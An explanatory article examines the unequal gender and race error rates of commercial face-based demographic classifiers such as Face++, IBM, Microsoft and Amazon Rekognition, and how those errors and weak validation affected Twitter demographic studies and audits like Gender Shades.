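# Unequal errors in commercial face-based demographic classifiers and their effect on social-media research

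## What face-based demographic classifiers do and how researchers use them

A face-based demographic classifier is software that assigns a gender, race or age label to a face in an image, without identifying the person. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii, which runs the service Face++, sold such classifiers over the internet in the 2010s, and some still do. The intended customers were largely businesses. The Face++ product page *Face Attributes*, for example, lists customer analysis and advertising as the uses. Social scientists used the same services to study who was posting on Twitter and other platforms, where a profile picture was one of the few clues to an account holder's gender, race or age.

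The labels contain errors, and the error rates differ between groups. The Gender Shades audit of 2018 found commercial gender classifiers least accurate for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women are a subgroup, meaning people who share a combination of traits. A study that sorts accounts by such labels and compares the groups carries those errors into its results. How much the errors distort the results depends on details that a single accuracy figure leaves out.

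### From image to label

Researchers use these services through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends an image and gets a short structured text in reply. The service first finds the faces in the image, a step that Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents for its image-analysis service, Rekognition, in *detect-faces*. For each face, the reply gives the coordinates of a box around it, a confidence value for whether the box contains a face, and the positions of landmarks such as the pupils, the nose and the corners of the mouth. One reply can cover up to 100 faces, so a researcher who sends a group photograph still has to decide which face belongs to the account holder. Detection works best on faces turned straight toward the camera. The service may miss a face in profile or behind a hand, and then the account gets no label.

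A trained deep learning network then scores the face by passing the image through many layers of calculation, which end in a score for each possible label. Training sets the network's parameters, which number in the hundreds of thousands according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, by repeatedly adjusting them against a very large collection of labeled photographs. Because no programmer writes rules such as "long hair means a woman", it is hard to see from outside which features of a face affect the result. Pew Research Center investigated this by covering parts of people's faces and running the altered photographs through its own model, in an exercise that accompanies its *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019).

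The classifier finishes by returning a label, sometimes with a confidence score. In AWS's sample response, the gender is "Male" with a confidence of 99.6, the age is between 32 and 48, and the face has a beard with a confidence of 86.2. AWS describes the score as a number from 0 to 100 indicating how likely the prediction is to be correct, and advises customers who are sensitive to errors to discard results below a threshold they choose. Only testing can establish whether a score of 99 means that 99 in 100 labels are correct for every kind of face.

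Face recognition differs from demographic classification, although people often use the name for both. *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018), for example, tested face detection and demographic labels but not identity matching. Recognition turns a face into a template, a numerical representation of that person, and compares it with other templates. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its face service distinguishes verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, from identification, which looks for one face among many in a database. The models that assign attributes create no template and cannot identify anyone. Error rates for one task therefore do not apply to the other, and a service that matches passport photographs well may still be poor at labelling gender.

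### What the services returned and what they cost

Jung and colleagues compared the four services that researchers were then most likely to use. The table gives what each one returned in 2018.

| Service | Gender | Race | Age | Free use | Price per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Male or female | White, Black or Asian | One age and a range | 1 image a second | $0.0001 |
| IBM | Male or female, with confidence | None | Minimum and maximum | 250 images a day | $0.004 |
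| Amazon | Male or female, with confidence | None | Low and high | 5,000 images a month | $0.001 |
| Microsoft | Male or female | None | One age, with decimals | 30,000 images a month | $0.0015 |

Face++ called its race label "ethnicity". Jung and colleagues objected that its three categories are races, since "Asian" alone includes Korean, Japanese and other ethnicities. They also found that IBM's service labeled several images "woman" with a confidence score of zero, so a study that stored only the label would have counted these non-answers as women.

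Face-based classifiers appeal to researchers because platforms rarely disclose their users' demographics and labelling by hand is slow. By 2016, one study of hashtags had run the profile pictures of 350,000 Twitter users through Face++. At 2018 list prices, that many pictures would have cost $35 with Face++ and $1,400 with IBM, the most expensive of the four services. Face++'s free allowance of one image a second would have covered them in just over four days. Researchers also wanted data on race. *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, a scoping review of the literature up to May 2021, found 67 studies that had assigned a race or ethnicity to Twitter users, by hand or by computer. The studies drew on material that included names, pictures, profile texts and locations. Face++ was the only one of the four services that could label race from a face.

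### How to count the errors

Testing a classifier requires a set of faces with reference labels, which the tester treats as true. These labels may come from the people themselves, from records, or from annotators who looked at the pictures. A confusion matrix counts the faces with each combination of reference label and classifier label. Here is an invented matrix for 100 faces, 40 of women and 60 of men.

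| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| **Men** | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| **Total** | 37 | 63 | 100 |

Suppose a classifier labels 40 women and 60 men, and gets 34 of the women and 57 of the men right. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here 91 of 100, or 91%. Recall is the share of a group's members that the classifier labels correctly, which is 85% for women (34 of 40) and 95% for men (57 of 60). Precision is the share of people given a group's label who belong to that group. The classifier labels 37 people "woman", and 34 of them are women, so its precision is 92% for women. For men it is 90% (57 of 63).

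These measures can move in opposite directions when the mix of people changes. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall rates, labels 1,000 accounts of which only 100 belong to women. It correctly labels 85 of the women but also labels 45 men as women. Only 65% of the 130 accounts labelled "woman" now belong to women, yet aggregate accuracy has risen to 94%. An accuracy figure from one sample is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the labels are in another, even if the software has not changed.

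None of the measures can be better than the reference label. A person's self-identified gender or race is what the person would say if asked, whereas perceived gender or race is what other people infer from appearance. A classifier can only estimate perceived gender or race. Microsoft describes its outputs as "predictions of the perceived attributes", and AWS warns that a male actor wearing a long-haired wig and earrings might be classified as female. When a person's perceived and self-identified gender or race differ, a label can match every annotator's judgment and still be wrong about how the person identifies.

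The labels in training data are often people's judgments of faces. For *FairFace* (2021), Kärkkäinen and Joo collected 108,501 face photographs, with roughly equal numbers from seven race groups. Three paid online workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and the researchers kept a label if two of the workers agreed. They counted Latino as a race because, they argued, annotators can judge it from a face, though they noted that many classifications treat it as an ethnicity. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. A classifier trained on such data will put every face into one of the seven groups, including the faces of people who belong to none of them.

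### What is on sale now

Most of the services in the 2018 comparison have since changed what they offer. IBM left the market and shut down its API in June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States.

Microsoft withdrew gender labels two years later. It announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that new customers would lose access to gender, age and several other attributes from June 21, 2022, and existing customers after June 30, 2023. It argued that open access to such predictions could subject people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept the capabilities for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. However, Microsoft's *Face detection with Image Analysis 3.2* lists gender as retired but age only as limited, and invites customers with a responsible use to write in.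 The sample reply on the same page still includes the gender "Female" and an age of 23. The change log in Microsoft's *What's new in Azure Face*, which runs to March 2026, records no return of the gender label.

Amazon still sells both gender and age prediction through Rekognition. AWS's *FaceDetail* reference page lists a predicted gender and an age range for each face, but no attribute for race. AWS closed two other Rekognition features, for streaming video and bulk image analysis, to new customers on April 30, 2026, but left the rest of the service unchanged, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. AWS recommends against using the gender labels for decisions that affect an individual's rights, privacy or access to services. It considers them best suited to aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of female users on a social media platform. That advice is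 sound only if the errors are small or cancel out in the total. In the invented matrix above, the errors do not quite meet either condition, and the classifier counts 37 women where there are 40.

Face++ also remains on sale, with free and pay-as-you-go access. Its product page lists age, gender, and attributes such as "beauty" and skin status, but not race or ethnicity. The API may still return a race or ethnicity label, since a product page is not a technical specification.

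If Face++ has dropped race, it followed most of the industry. Kärkkäinen and Joo wrote in 2021 that most commercial providers had stopped offering a race classifier, and attributed this to public incidents such as Google Photos tagging Black people as gorillas. The documentation for Tencent Cloud's *DetectFace*, updated in May 2026, lists gender and age among its attributes but not race. Some smaller companies have been exceptions. SkyBiometry's documentation lists white, black, Asian, Indian and Hispanic as values for ethnicity, and Clarifai's *New Demographics Workflow* introduced seven groups for "multicultural appearance" and replaced male and female with "masculine" and "feminine". Researchers can also classify race without a vendor, because Kärkkäinen and Joo publicly released their data and trained models.

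### What the law and the platforms allow

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, which can include face images, to infer their race. The ban does not cover inferring gender or age. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A classifier that a university builds for its own study fits this exemption much better than a commercial service with researchers among its customers. The ban has another exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, but it is uncertain whether this would cover profile pictures labelled by race for a study of the people in them.

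X, formerly Twitter, restricts the same practice by contract. Its developer policy forbids anyone using its API from inferring a user's racial or ethnic origin or storing such an inference. The policy permits aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as user names or account numbers, and has no separate exemption for academics. A dataset with a race label next to each account number, which such studies normally need, therefore violates the policy.

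### The "over 90%" figure

Studies that use these labels usually report one overall accuracy figure, if they report any. Jung and colleagues gave the field such figures in their comparison of classifiers. On 373 Twitter profile pictures, gender accuracy was 99% for Microsoft, 98% for Amazon, 93% for Face++ and 78% for IBM. For race, Face++ was correct on 93 of 100 celebrities. Both tests were fairly easy. The celebrity photographs were clear portraits, and the Twitter pictures excluded ambiguous faces because they came from a set on which three crowd workers had all agreed. Jung and colleagues suspected that picture quality had helped the race result, and they left accuracy within subgroups to future research.

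That gap matters because social scientists usually use individual labels to study groups. They want to know what share of a conversation comes from women, or whether Black and White users behave differently. Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that uneven accuracy can make such analyses over- or underestimate particular groups. A study's group-level results may therefore be unreliable even if its classifier is "over 90% accurate".

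## From profile picture to labelled sample

Most social-media studies that use face-based labels follow the same steps. The researchers collect accounts, discard those without a usable profile picture, send the remaining pictures to a classification service and store the labels it returns. Every step removes users. For those who remain, all later calculations treat the label as the person's gender, race or age, whether or not it is right.

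### Four million users, 1.7 million labels

In *Who Makes Trends?* (2017), Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues studied whose posts turn a subject into a trending topic on Twitter. From July to September 2016 they collected a 1% random sample of all tweets, which contained more than 340 million tweets from about 50 million users, and kept the users they could place in the United States. Sampling tweets rather than users favours people who tweet often, so the sample was already skewed towards them before anyone examined the profile pictures.

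Chakraborty and colleagues used profile pictures and Face++ because names and profile texts would have covered fewer people. An earlier study they cite had found no proper name for 66% of its users, and a search for phrases such as "21 yr old" yielded an age for only 0.2% of their own users. They dropped users who still had Twitter's default picture and those in whose picture Face++ detected no face or more than one. They also lost everyone who had changed their picture after its web address was stored, because the change makes the stored address useless.

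About four million US users had a valid picture address, and the procedure gave about 1.7 million of them a gender label, a race label and an estimated age. The researchers sorted the ages into four groups.

The researchers then used the labels to compare the promoters of each topic, the users who had tweeted about it before it trended, with all 1.7 million users, who stood for the US Twitter population. They did this for the 1,430 hashtags with at least 100 labelled promoters. Women, Black users and middle-aged users often made up a smaller share of the promoters than of the population, and middle-aged Black women were the most underrepresented. This last finding depends on correct age, race and gender labels for the same face.

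### Followers and hashtags

In *White, Man, and Highly Followed* (2017), Messias, Vikatos and Benevenuto used the same labelled users to study inequality in follower counts. White men were 32% of the labelled users but 42% of the 1% with the most followers. Black women's share of that top 1% was 56% lower than their share of the whole sample. The researchers also drew 1,000 users from each of six groups by race and gender, and labelled some of the accounts these users followed. Black users followed other Black users 2.24 times as often as the make-up of the sample would predict.

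Messias and colleagues give a different account of how the sample came about. They began with 6.29 million US users and discarded 4.32 million who had no profile picture or had changed it by December 2016. They sent the other 1.97 million pictures to Face++ and kept 1.67 million with exactly one face. The two accounts can both be true only if about half of the four million users with pictures changed them within about five months and 85% of the remaining pictures showed exactly one face. Other studies found far fewer faces. The papers also differ on the makeup of the sample. Chakraborty and colleagues report more Black women than Black men (7.1% against 6.6%), while Messias and colleagues report fewer (6.5% against 7.8%).

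An and Weber (2016), in *#greysanatomy versus #yankees*, asked which hashtags different groups use. They found about 2.3 million Twitter accounts whose stated location included words such as "nyc" or "brooklyn". Of these, 767,300 were active, meaning they were more than three months old and had at least ten tweets, including one in the last three months. Face++ found a face for 49% of the active users. Some of those accounts had been deleted or protected, which left 346,050 people with both labels and tweets, rounded to "350K" in the paper's summary.

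An and Weber then ranked hashtags by the number of users in each group. The hashtag #blacklivesmatter came fourth among users labelled African American and 19th among those labelled White. They describe their labels as "noisy-at-individual but stable-in-aggregate". A large sample averages out chance variation but not systematic misclassification, meaning errors that are related to another variable in the analysis, such as skin tone. A service that mislabels one group more often than another will do so whether the sample has 350 users or 350,000.

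### Who drops out

Researchers usually don't examine the pictures they discard, but Jung, An and colleagues (2017) did in *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*. They collected the profile pictures of 10,309 Twitter users who had retweeted or replied to a large media company. Face++ found at least one face in 34.6% of the pictures and exactly one in 30.8%.

| Study | Users considered | Rule for keeping a user | Users kept |
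|---|---|---|---|
| An and Weber | 767,300 | A detected face | 377,410 (49%) |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | About 4 million | Unchanged picture, exactly one face | About 1.7 million (42%) |
| Messias and colleagues | 1,968,643 | Exactly one face | 1,670,863 (85%) |
| Jung and colleagues, 2017 | 10,309 | Exactly one face | 3,177 (31%) |

A profile picture with one detected face may show someone other than the account holder. Jung and colleagues checked by eye the 3,177 pictures in which Face++ had found one face, but by then 775 of the users had replaced theirs. Of the other 2,402 pictures, 2,039 showed one person who could reasonably be the account holder. The paper gives this share as 80%, but the counts work out at 85%. Another 180 pictures showed several people, 121 showed figures such as Superman, and the remaining 62 were mostly memes and celebrities. The true share may be lower than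 85%, since nobody asked the users, and a picture of a relative could have been counted as the account holder.

Jung and colleagues examined 2,488 of the 6,743 pictures discarded because Face++ had found no face, and judged that 688 (28%) most likely showed the user. In 250 of these only half the face was visible. Others showed people in glasses or sunglasses, lying down, very small in the frame or with their backs turned. Another 59 showed a complete and recognisable face that Face++ had missed for no obvious reason.

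If the checked pictures are typical, these counts imply that the procedure excluded roughly 1,900 users who had posted a picture of themselves because Face++ found no face in it. The one-face rule kept roughly 2,700 users whose picture plausibly showed them. Leaving group photographs aside, the procedure therefore lost about four in ten of the users who had shown themselves.

The loss also depends on the platform. *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (Zhong, Chang and colleagues, 2017) compared the profile pictures of people who had linked their accounts on several networks. On LinkedIn, 90% of the pictures were portraits of one person, compared with fewer than 60% on Facebook and Instagram. Group portraits made up 15% of the pictures on Facebook and under 1% on LinkedIn.

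People's choice of picture varies with gender too. Among Facebook pictures with two faces, Zhong and colleagues found that women more often posed with someone of their own gender and generation, and men more often with someone younger or with a woman of about their age. Dropping group pictures may therefore remove different kinds of men and women. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) avoided this loss by keeping group pictures and using the first face that Face++ returned, but in a family photograph that face may belong to anyone in the family.

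### Whether detectors miss some groups more often

If a detector fails more often for one group, that group's share of the sample shrinks before any face is labelled. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, found a large gap of this kind in Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They first tested it on the official portraits of members of the US Congress, nearly all of which show the member looking at the camera against a plain background. The service recognised a woman in 75.5% of the women's portraits and a man in 85.8% of the men's.

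The gap was wider in 9,250 pictures that the politicians had tweeted. The service found 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men whom human coders saw in them, and it rarely reported people whom the coders did not see. A collection with equal numbers of women and men would appear to be 47% female at the portrait rates and 36% female at the rates for tweeted pictures.

These figures do not apply to Face++, however. Schwemmer and colleagues tested a Google feature that detects whole people among the objects in a picture, whereas Face++ detects faces. Google has since removed the feature's distinction between men and women.

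Audits of face detectors show the opposite pattern on gender. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson tested the detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on 66,662 pictures from four collections. They made 75 degraded versions of each picture, with effects such as blur, snow and digital noise. They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in a degraded version than in the original. Under a one-face rule, such a change can remove a user from the sample.

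In one collection, which had ratings on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin type used in dermatology, the error rate was 9.7% for people with darker skin (types IV to VI) and 8.5% for people with lighter skin (types I to III). Lighting made a larger difference, with an error rate of 12.5% in dim light and 7.8% in bright light. Errors were more common for older people than for younger people in every collection. They were also more common for masculine-presenting people than for feminine-presenting people in three of the four collections, with no significant difference in the fourth.

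A larger follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), by Dooley, Wei and colleagues, added three academic detectors and measured how far the box around the face changed in the degraded pictures. All six detectors were less stable for darker skin. They were less stable for masculine-presenting people in 19 of 24 comparisons, and less stable for feminine-presenting people in four. Dooley and colleagues suggest that hair may play a part, because it changes how much of the picture a person's head takes up, but they could not test this.

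Both audits treat a service's result for the original picture as correct, so a face that the service misses in both the original and the degraded picture never counts as an error. The audits can therefore show whose faces a service stops detecting when picture quality falls, but not whose faces it misses in good pictures. Neither audit covers Face++, which most of the studies described here used.

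The gap by skin type is also small. If half the users in a sample were darker-skinned, and the sample lost 9.7% of them and 8.5% of the others, 49.7% of the remaining users would be darker-skinned. Differences in who posts a clear picture of their own face could easily shift a sample by more than that, and no audit of a detector can measure those differences.

Researchers who start with the same accounts can also end up with different samples if they use different services. In a 2018 comparison by Jung and colleagues, each of the four services detected a face in at least 90% of the 373 Twitter pictures used to test gender labels, but all four detected one in only 80% of the pictures.

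### How the studies checked their labels

Chakraborty and colleagues drew 100 pictures at random from their data, had three volunteers label them, and used the majority judgment as the reference label. Face++ matched this label for gender in 88 cases, for race in 79 and for age group in 68. The volunteers agreed on the gender of every face, so the 12 gender errors occurred on faces that people found easy to classify.

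An and Weber used words in users' profile texts instead. Among 2,433 users who described themselves with words such as "wife" or "mom", Face++ labelled 82% as female. Among 2,033 with words such as "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86% as male. These are recall figures for each gender, which few of the other studies provide. An and Weber compared ages in a similar way but did not check race.

The volunteers judged the face in the picture, while the profile words describe the account holder. A mother who posts a picture of her son therefore produces an error in the second check but not in the first, which may be why the second check gave slightly lower figures. Suppose that 85% of one-face pictures show the account holder, that Face++ labels 88% of those correctly, and that a picture of someone else gives the right gender half the time. Accuracy for account holders would then be 82%. The inputs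 come from different samples, so the match with An and Weber's result may be partly luck. Either way, a check against annotators will miss this kind of error.

Many studies did less. Ten of the 67 studies in *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users* used Face++:

- Two did not measure its performance at all.
- One reported only that Face++ could identify race with at least 99% confidence for 9% of its users.
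- One counted how many users received a race label, without testing whether the labels were correct.
- One built a further classifier on top of Face++ and compared the result with users' stated nationality.
- Four, which shared all or part of one dataset, cited the average confidence score that Face++ attached to its own race labels. One of them, the study of trending topics, also ran the check on 100 pictures.
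- The tenth, by Huang and colleagues, checked 250 pictures.

Only two of the ten therefore compared Face++'s race labels with annotated pictures.

An average confidence score is a poor substitute for such a comparison. In the trending-topics data, the average was 95% for gender and 86% for race, both seven points above the measured accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues give these averages with margins of a few hundredths of a point. The margins are narrow because the data cover 1.7 million users, and they don't measure whether the labels are correct.

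The review recommends asking users about their own traits where possible. In 2015, for example, the British Social Attitudes Survey collected respondents' Twitter names along with their answers, which gave researchers self-reported traits to test labels against.

### What 100 pictures can show

A sample of 100 gives a fair idea of aggregate accuracy but very little information about accuracy within a subgroup. With 88 of 100 gender labels correct, true accuracy is probably between 80% and 93%; with 79 of 100 race labels correct, it is probably between 70% and 86%.

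Black women made up 7.13% of the labelled users in the trending-topics study, so a random 100 pictures would contain about seven of them. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how accurately Face++ classified them. The 12 gender errors could include anywhere from none to all of these women, and if they include all of them, Face++ was right for 95% of everyone else.

Even if Face++ labelled all seven Black women correctly, its true error rate for Black women could still be nearly 35%. At an error rate of 35%, each label would have a 65% chance of being right, and the chance of getting all seven right would be 0.65^7, or 0.049. That is just under one in twenty, the usual threshold for ruling a value out. A random sample of 100 would contain seven Black women on average but could easily contain only three, and three correct labels would be compatible with an error rate of 63%.

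The expected number also depends on Face++, because the 7.13% is calculated from Face++ labels. If the service mislabels many Black women, their true share of the sample differs from 7.13%.

A larger check would have been feasible for academic researchers at the time. Lowering the upper limit to 10% would require 29 Black women classified without error, which at the study's own shares means drawing about 400 pictures at random. A limit of 5% would require 59 Black women, or about 830 pictures. Kostakos, Pandya and colleagues (2018) compared Microsoft's age-group labels with manual labels for two samples of 1,163 and 659 Twitter users in *Inferring demographic data of marginalized users in Twitter with computer vision APIs*.

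Drawing extra pictures from the smaller groups would take even less work. However, if researchers pick those pictures by Face++ label, they measure precision but not recall. To find the Black women whom Face++ has labelled as men or as White, they must also check pictures that Face++ put in other groups.

### How accuracy figures passed from paper to paper

Researchers often relied on other people's tests. Messias and colleagues defended their labels with Face++'s average confidence and the volunteers' check on 100 pictures. They quoted how well the volunteers in that check agreed with one another (1.0 for gender and 0.865 for race, where 1 means complete agreement), but not how often Face++ agreed with the volunteers (88% for gender and 79% for race). They also credited An and Weber with showing that the method is accurate for gender and race, although An and Weber had not tested race.

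The 2018 comparison by Jung and colleagues gave later studies a more formal test to cite, but its design limits what it can support. For the Twitter part, the researchers took 1,000 random profile pictures and asked three crowd workers about each. All three agreed on the gender in 592 pictures, but the test used only 373 of these, and the researchers do not explain what happened to the other 219. Face++ detected a face in all 373, yet on a noisier collection of 52,478 photographs it had the lowest detection rate of the four services, at 62%. The researchers may have chosen the 373 from pictures in which Face++ had already found a face. If so, the test left out the pictures that were hardest for Face++.

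The race test used 100 celebrities, of whom 33 were White, 33 Black and 34 Asian. Forty-seven of the 100 were women, so perhaps 15 were Black women, and Jung and colleagues published no separate result for Black women. Clear portraits are also easier to classify. Dooley and colleagues compared Amazon's gender labels with the gender people reported for themselves and found that the labels were wrong for 9.1% of the original pictures and 21.6% of the degraded ones.

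Two years later, Huang and colleagues cited this comparison in support of a collection of tweets in five languages, assembled to test whether hate-speech detectors treat groups of authors differently. They had labelled the authors with Face++, and wrote that earlier research had found it 93% accurate for gender and 92% accurate for ethnicity. The gender figure matches the result on Twitter pictures, but the race result was also 93%, and 92% was Face++'s gender accuracy across all the test pictures combined. They also described Face++ as the most accurate tool on Twitter data. It detected the most faces there, but came third of four for gender and second for age. The race result came from celebrity portraits, not Twitter pictures.

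Huang and colleagues also checked Face++ themselves. Three crowd workers labelled 50 pictures for each language, and Face++ matched the majority for 94% of the pictures on gender and 88% on race. Race had only two values, white and non-white, so a Black author whom Face++ had labelled Asian would count as correct. The mix of users also raised the measured accuracy. Accuracy on race was 96% in the Italian sample, but Face++ had labelled 98% of all the Italian authors white, and labelling everybody white would probably have been about as accurate.

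### Labelling people who do not exist

Researchers now also apply the procedure to AI-generated pictures. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) prompted two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, producing 3,200 images. DeepFace, an open-source program rather than a commercial service, then labelled the gender, race and age of the largest face in each image.

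By these labels, 94% of Gemini's people were women and 71% of GPT's were men. More than 96% of all the faces were white.

Two of the earlier difficulties don't arise with generated images. The software found a face in every image, so none were dropped from the sample, and a generated person has no identity that could differ from their appearance. The labels can still differ from how people would perceive the faces. Balestri calls them "consistent proxies" rather than ground truth, and the methods include no comparison with human labels.

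The gender results are so lopsided that moderate error rates would not reverse them. The race results are harder to judge, because DeepFace labelled only 38 of the 3,200 faces Black, all of them from GPT, and a few mistakes among the white-labelled faces could change that count considerably. Balestri also measured skin colour directly from the pixels and found that Gemini's people, none of whom DeepFace had labelled Black, were darker on average than GPT's. The two findings are compatible, since people of many races have medium skin tones, but human labels for a few hundred of the images would have shown how far to trust the race counts.

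## Errors in gender labels by skin tone and gender

A random sample of 100 profile pictures contains too few Black women to measure how often a service mislabels their gender. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) avoided this problem by building a test set with at least roughly 270 people in each of four subgroups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. All three commercial services they tested did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the faces but accounted for well over half of the errors.

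### A test on 1,270 parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries where people's skin tones tend to be near one end of the range or the other. Earlier test sets were less balanced. In Adience, which was built to test gender and age classifiers, 86% of the people had lighter skin. In IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

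Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, assigned each parliamentarian a gender and a Fitzpatrick skin type, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The two researchers then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", because skin type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one step. They based the gender labels on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. The labels therefore record perceived gender, since nobody asked the parliamentarians how they identify.

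In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM. The table shows the share of each subgroup that received the wrong gender label.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% as printed, probably 9.8% | 0.8% |
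| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The error rates of 34.7% and 0.8% often used to summarise the study come from different services. The first is IBM's rate for darker-skinned women, and the second is Face++'s rate for lighter-skinned men. The largest gap within a single service was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so each service's error rate for this group has a margin of five or six percentage points either way. IBM and Face++ are therefore effectively tied for the highest error rate for darker-skinned women, but the gaps between the subgroups are far too large to be chance.

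The portraits also offered favorable conditions for classification, with posed subjects, fairly even light, and neutral or smiling expressions. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, such as most profile pictures.

### Two problems in the published results

The paper's main results table has rows labeled PPV (positive predictive value), which normally means precision, and TPR (true positive rate), which normally means recall. The Face++ results show that the two labels are swapped.

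For Face++, the paper gives a PPV of 78.7% for women and 99.3% for men. If these figures are recall, the service correctly labelled 445 of the 566 women and 699 of the 704 men, and the confusion matrix looks like this:

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 445 | 121 | 566 |
| **Men** | 5 | 699 | 704 |
| **Total** | 450 | 820 | 1,270 |

Precision for women is then 445 out of 450, or 98.9%, which matches the TPR row. For men it is 699 out of 820, or 85.2%, and the paper prints 85.1%. If 98.9% and 85.1% were recall instead, Face++ would have labelled 560 women and 105 men as women, and its precision for women would be 84%, not the printed 78.7%. Buolamwini's master's thesis, also called *Gender Shades* (2017), confirms that the 78.7% is recall. It reports the same test by true gender and puts the share of women labelled as women at 78.6%.

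The mix-up between precision and recall does not affect the widely cited error rates, which are one minus recall, as most readers assume. The 78.7% figure for Face++ is recall, the share of women it labelled correctly. Reading it as precision would wrongly suggest that about a fifth of the people Face++ labelled as women were men. Nearly all of them were women, but women also made up about 15% of the people labelled "man", and 23% among darker-skinned people. A study that used these labels would have undercounted women and included many of them in its results for men.

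The other problem is the paper's 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter-skinned women, which is inconsistent with its other Face++ figures. Face++ mislabelled 4.7% of the 681 lighter-skinned people, or 32 people. Three of them were among the 385 lighter-skinned men, for whom the error rate was 0.8%. The other 29 were among the 296 lighter-skinned women, which gives an error rate of 9.8%. Buolamwini's thesis, which divides people by skin type slightly differently, reports 9.86%.

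The corrected figure gives Face++ the highest error rate of the three services on lighter-skinned women, whereas the printed figure puts its error rate below IBM's. In 2017, Face++, which most of the Twitter studies used, mislabelled the gender of about one in ten lighter-skinned women, even in official portraits.

### Whether the photographs explain the gap

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose. Image quality, rather than skin, face or hair, could therefore explain the services' errors on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking at South Africa alone. Its parliamentary portraits had the most consistent pose and lighting, and their resolution was comparable to that of the European portraits. Of its 437 members, 346 were darker-skinned and 91 were lighter-skinned.

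The gap remained, with Microsoft mislabelling 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and 0.5% of the darker-skinned men, while IBM mislabelled 33.1% and 5.7%. The paper reports a 0.0% error for Face++ on lighter-skinned women here, but the other figures in the row imply about two errors among 27 women. With either figure, differences between the countries' photographs cannot account for most of the gap.

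Picture quality seems to explain Face++'s failures to detect a face much better than it explains the wrong gender labels. The error rates in Buolamwini's thesis leave out undetected faces, but their number can be calculated from those rates and each group's share of the errors. Face++ returned a label for 1,230 of the 1,270 people, and 38 of the 40 it missed had darker skin. Of those 38, 32 were in the Rwandan and Senegalese parliaments, whose photographs varied more in pose and lighting. In South Africa, it missed six of 349 darker-skinned people (1.7%) and one of 88 lighter-skinned people (1.1%).

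### The re-audit of August 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before the public release. IBM released a new version of its service within 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ within about 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions on August 21, 2018. They added services from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face-recognition company. The table gives each service's error rate for darker-skinned women, the worst subgroup every time, and the gap in percentage points between that rate and the rate for the service's best subgroup.

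| Service | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Error for darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | 31.4% |

The three original companies improved greatly without becoming less accurate for any group, since their overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's results show that aggregate accuracy can hide large errors for one group. It mislabelled nearly a third of darker-skinned women, although it was wrong for only 8.7% of all the portraits and, in the same year, scored 98% on the Twitter pictures that Jung and colleagues used to compare services.

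The older Twitter studies by An and Weber, Chakraborty and colleagues, and Messias and colleagues all used Face++ before the update. The 2017 error rates are therefore the closest guide to the errors in their labels, although the researchers may have used an even earlier version that nobody audited.

Raji and Buolamwini warned that good results on these portraits might not carry over to other faces. They had not given the pictures to any company, but the 2018 paper contained enough information for a company to collect the same portraits and tune its software to them.

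### What happens when low-confidence labels are removed

After the update, IBM published an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own reconstruction of the benchmark, where the auditors had measured 16.97%. The figures differ because IBM counted only labels with a confidence above 99%, while the auditors accepted whichever gender had the higher score, as a customer who kept every label would.

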